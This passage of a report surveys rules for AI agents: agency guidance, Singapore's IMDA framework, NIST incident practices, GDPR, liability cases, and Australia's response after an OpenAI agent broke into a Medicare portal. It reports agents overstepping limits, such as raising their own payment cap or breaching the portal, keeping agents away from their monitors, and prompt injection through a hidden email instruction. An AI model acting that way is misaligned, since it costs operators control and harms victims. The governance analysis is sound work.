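The agencies recommend that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. These recommendations are not legally binding, and the guidance includes a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

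The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. They write that small changes in wording can alter security test results, and that the tests only partly reflect real working conditions. Lists of known threats may also leave out attacks that work only on agents. Until testing improves, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

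The same document also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and new credentials for each privileged action. It suggests deploying agents in phases, with more access and independence in each. Organisations would have little need for this advice if they permanently limited agents to low-risk tasks. The introduction says to use agents "only" for such tasks, but the conclusion recommends "beginning with" them, which is easier to reconcile with the other advice. A permanent limit makes most sense for defence and critical infrastructure, which the agencies had particularly in mind.

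### Singapore's alternative

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January. The revision of 20 May drew on comments from more than 60 companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the revision separates the duties of companies that provide agent platforms from those of companies that build applications on them. The framework recommends measures but sets no penalties.

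IMDA accepts riskier uses if the organisation limits them first. It argues that risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and that an organisation can reduce both. IMDA calls access to data and the power to make changes "double-edged swords", since an agent is much less useful without them. It also considers constant human oversight impractical at scale. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry MDDI, presents this as a balance between guardrails and room for innovation.

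The two positions conflict over the invoice agent. The six agencies' advice, read strictly, rules out payments, while IMDA's allows them with caps and approvals. They also conflict over sensitive documents. IMDA's examples of good practice include Bank of Singapore's agents, which read clients' tax filings, and those filings are clearly sensitive.

They agree more about immature products. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw as it comes in any system that handles sensitive data or financial transactions.

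For payments, Singapore's approach suits the wholesaler better, because a daily cap and a fixed account number limit the possible loss to a known amount. The agencies' caution is more persuasive for data, since nobody can cap the harm from a leaked file in the same way. Another weakness of IMDA's approach is that it lets each organisation decide how much remaining risk is tolerable, even though suppliers or customers who had no say may bear part of the loss.

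### What the United States has published

NIST began its programme on agents in January 2026, when its AI center asked developers, deployers and researchers how they secure agents, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. In February it announced a wider effort, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), in which it promises "voluntary guidelines" to support industry-led standards.

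The work on agent identity is voluntary too. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues leaves each organisation responsible for its own risk assessment. The design principles of 27 October are a starting point for demonstrations and a practice guide.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during agent training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary. They include restricting agents to an approved list of network destinations, keeping agents away from the systems that monitor them, and, before restarting, replaying the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it.

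The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed them. It would be a control incident if the invoice agent raised its own payment cap to finish a job, but not if it paid a fraudster because of a hidden instruction in an email, even though the company would still lose the money. A company that logs only control incidents would therefore miss many cases in which its agent does harm.

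None of these documents binds a private company by itself, but voluntary advice can acquire legal weight indirectly. A customer can write it into a contract, and a lawyer in a negligence case can cite published practice as evidence of what reasonable care required. National Law Review expects the ten practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. That seems likely for AI developers but less likely for the wholesaler, which doesn't train models and couldn't preserve a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as evidence.

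NIST plans to revise its main handbook on security incidents, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Laws that already bind the wholesaler

#### Personal data

Three GDPR principles limit what an agent may do with information about people, although the regulation has no chapter on agents. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Minimisation allows the company to process only the data it needs for those purposes. The security principle requires it to protect the data in a way that matches the risk, including against unauthorised access and accidental loss.

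The clerk's note that the packaging supplier's owner is in hospital raises all three issues. The agent doesn't need the note to check a bill, so loading it into the context window is hard to justify under minimisation. Using it to decide which suppliers look financially weak would be a new purpose. Sending it to the sales assistant would disclose information the company had a duty to protect. The note is also health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data.

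The GDPR does not protect the price of €0.46 a box, because it covers personal data and not companies' commercial terms. If the agent reveals a rival's price, the rival has to rely on its contract with the wholesaler or on trade secret law. A company that checks its agent only for GDPR compliance could overlook the data its suppliers care about most.

Regulators have begun to apply these principles to agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a very similar law, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The report said organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and listed overly broad purposes among the risks. A purpose such as "helping with finance" would be too broad, because almost any use of the ledger fits it. In February the Dutch data protection authority warned against running OpenClaw and similar experimental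 agents on systems with sensitive data. Both regulators were interpreting existing law, not adding to it.

Fines for breaking the GDPR's principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People who suffer harm can also claim compensation, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make those claims harder to resist. In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court held that the organisation must show its security was adequate, although a breach alone doesn't prove that it wasn't. In *juris*, from April 2024, a legal database company blamed an employee after it kept sending advertising to a customer who had objected. The court ruled that a company can't escape liability merely because someone under its authority ignored its instructions.

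Both cases concerned people and ordinary software, but it would be odd if an organization had a better excuse when an agent ignored its instructions than when an employee did. The wholesaler's permission record and its logs of refused calls would be much stronger evidence of adequate security than a sentence in the agent's instructions.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers' bills is not normally high-risk. If the wholesaler also used it to rank applicants for the clerk's job, that use would be high-risk.

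In the EU, a company that deploys a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider will have to build in logging, human oversight and protection against attacks. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

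The delay doesn't suspend other law. A recruitment agent that reads applicants' medical histories without a valid reason already breaks the GDPR.

#### Financial rules

Banks and insurers face stricter rules about who is responsible. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, a firm must record which senior manager is responsible for each important area. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, makes a financial firm's board ultimately responsible for its technology risks.

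If a bank ran the invoice agent, a named executive or the board would therefore be responsible for it and could not blame the software. The wholesaler is not a financial firm, so it names the finance manager as owner by choice.

#### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027. These laws bind the companies that develop the models, not the businesses that use them. An American wholesaler shopping for an invoice agent would have no duties under them, but it could read the model developer's published framework before choosing a product.

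### Who answers for an unauthorised act?

An agent can't be sued or fined, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Four parties might instead be liable for what it does. Details differ between countries, but the usual position is as follows.

| Party | Why it might have to answer | What limits its liability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the wholesaler) | Its contracts with suppliers, data protection law, negligence | It may recover some of the loss from others |
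| Vendor of the agent | Its contract with the wholesaler | Exclusions and caps in that contract |
| Model developer | Its contract with the vendor, negligence, product liability | It often has no contract with the wholesaler or the injured supplier |
| User (the clerk or manager) | Her employment contract; criminal law if she misuses the agent on purpose | Her employer usually answers to outsiders for mistakes she makes at work |

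The deployer is normally held liable first, because the injured person dealt with it and not with its suppliers. IMDA also considers deployers accountable for what their agents do.

The best-known decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

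The case is modest evidence because other courts don't have to follow the tribunal, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent acts. Still, a company would be tempted to make the airline's failed argument about its own agent. California law has since barred a version of that argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable.

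Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the deals, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program could only do what he had written.

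That test is hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent orders 40,000 boxes instead of 4,000. Nobody at the wholesaler intended the order or wrote code that would produce it. But the order looked ordinary and came from the customer's usual account, so a court would probably protect the seller if it had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the order had been for four million boxes, the seller should have asked the wholesaler whether it was correct.

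#### Passing the loss on

After paying its supplier or customer, the wholesaler can try to recover the money from the vendor. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on the contract, and software contracts often cap the vendor's liability. If the cap is one year's fees, say €12,000, the wholesaler would bear most of a €200,000 loss. IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance and data protection obligations in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if the terms leave gaps.

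Contracts matter for incident notice as well as for money. Participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The wholesaler might require its vendor to report a breach within 24 hours, give notice before switching models, and hand over the agent's logs on request. Without the logs, the wholesaler may be unable to prove whether the model, the vendor's software or its own settings caused a wrong payment.

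A claim against the model developer is harder. The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so the wholesaler couldn't use it to recover the €5,520 it sent to a fraudster.

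The cause of a failure should affect how the parties share the cost. If the finance manager gave the agent the clerk's login despite the vendor's advice, the wholesaler has a weak claim against the vendor. If she set a €5,000 cap and the vendor's payment form failed to enforce it, the claim is much stronger. A written grant therefore helps settle who pays, as well as limiting the agent.

### Australia after the Medicare incident

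OpenAI both developed and operated the agent that broke into the Medicare statistics portal. That makes it easier than usual to say who should be held responsible, but Australia has not prosecuted anyone. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales argued in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking".

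Australia's computer offences generally depend on what a person intended and knew, and OpenAI says the break-in was unintentional. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

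In December 2025 the Australian government dropped the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that it had promised in 2024, as Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* explains. In July 2026, before the breach became known, Albanese announced that he would try to legislate national AI standards after all. The breach then strengthened the case for legislation.

On 10 November the government set out what it wants:

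- a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties
- mandatory safety and security measures for developers of the most powerful models
- independent checks of those models by the AI Safety Institute
- rapid notification of cyber security incidents

It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model does harm and the company that developed it didn't take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. In OpenAI's case, they could ask why a model without the usual safeguards had live internet access.

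A parliamentary committee went into more detail in its final report, making 46 recommendations. It wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies. It also wants to stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently. This protection would give companies less reason to delay reporting an incident, as OpenAI did. But a regulator might struggle to prove separately what the company had already admitted. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that none of the recommendations changes current law.

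White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes duties for AI developers, including risk assessments, security controls and incident reports. The Australian government expects to give more details of its standards by the end of 2026 and introduce them in parliament in 2027. Under the plans announced so far, an Australian wholesaler that gave its invoice agent a clerk's login would have no new duties. Its suppliers would still have to rely on contract, privacy and negligence law if the agent leaked their data or failed to pay them.
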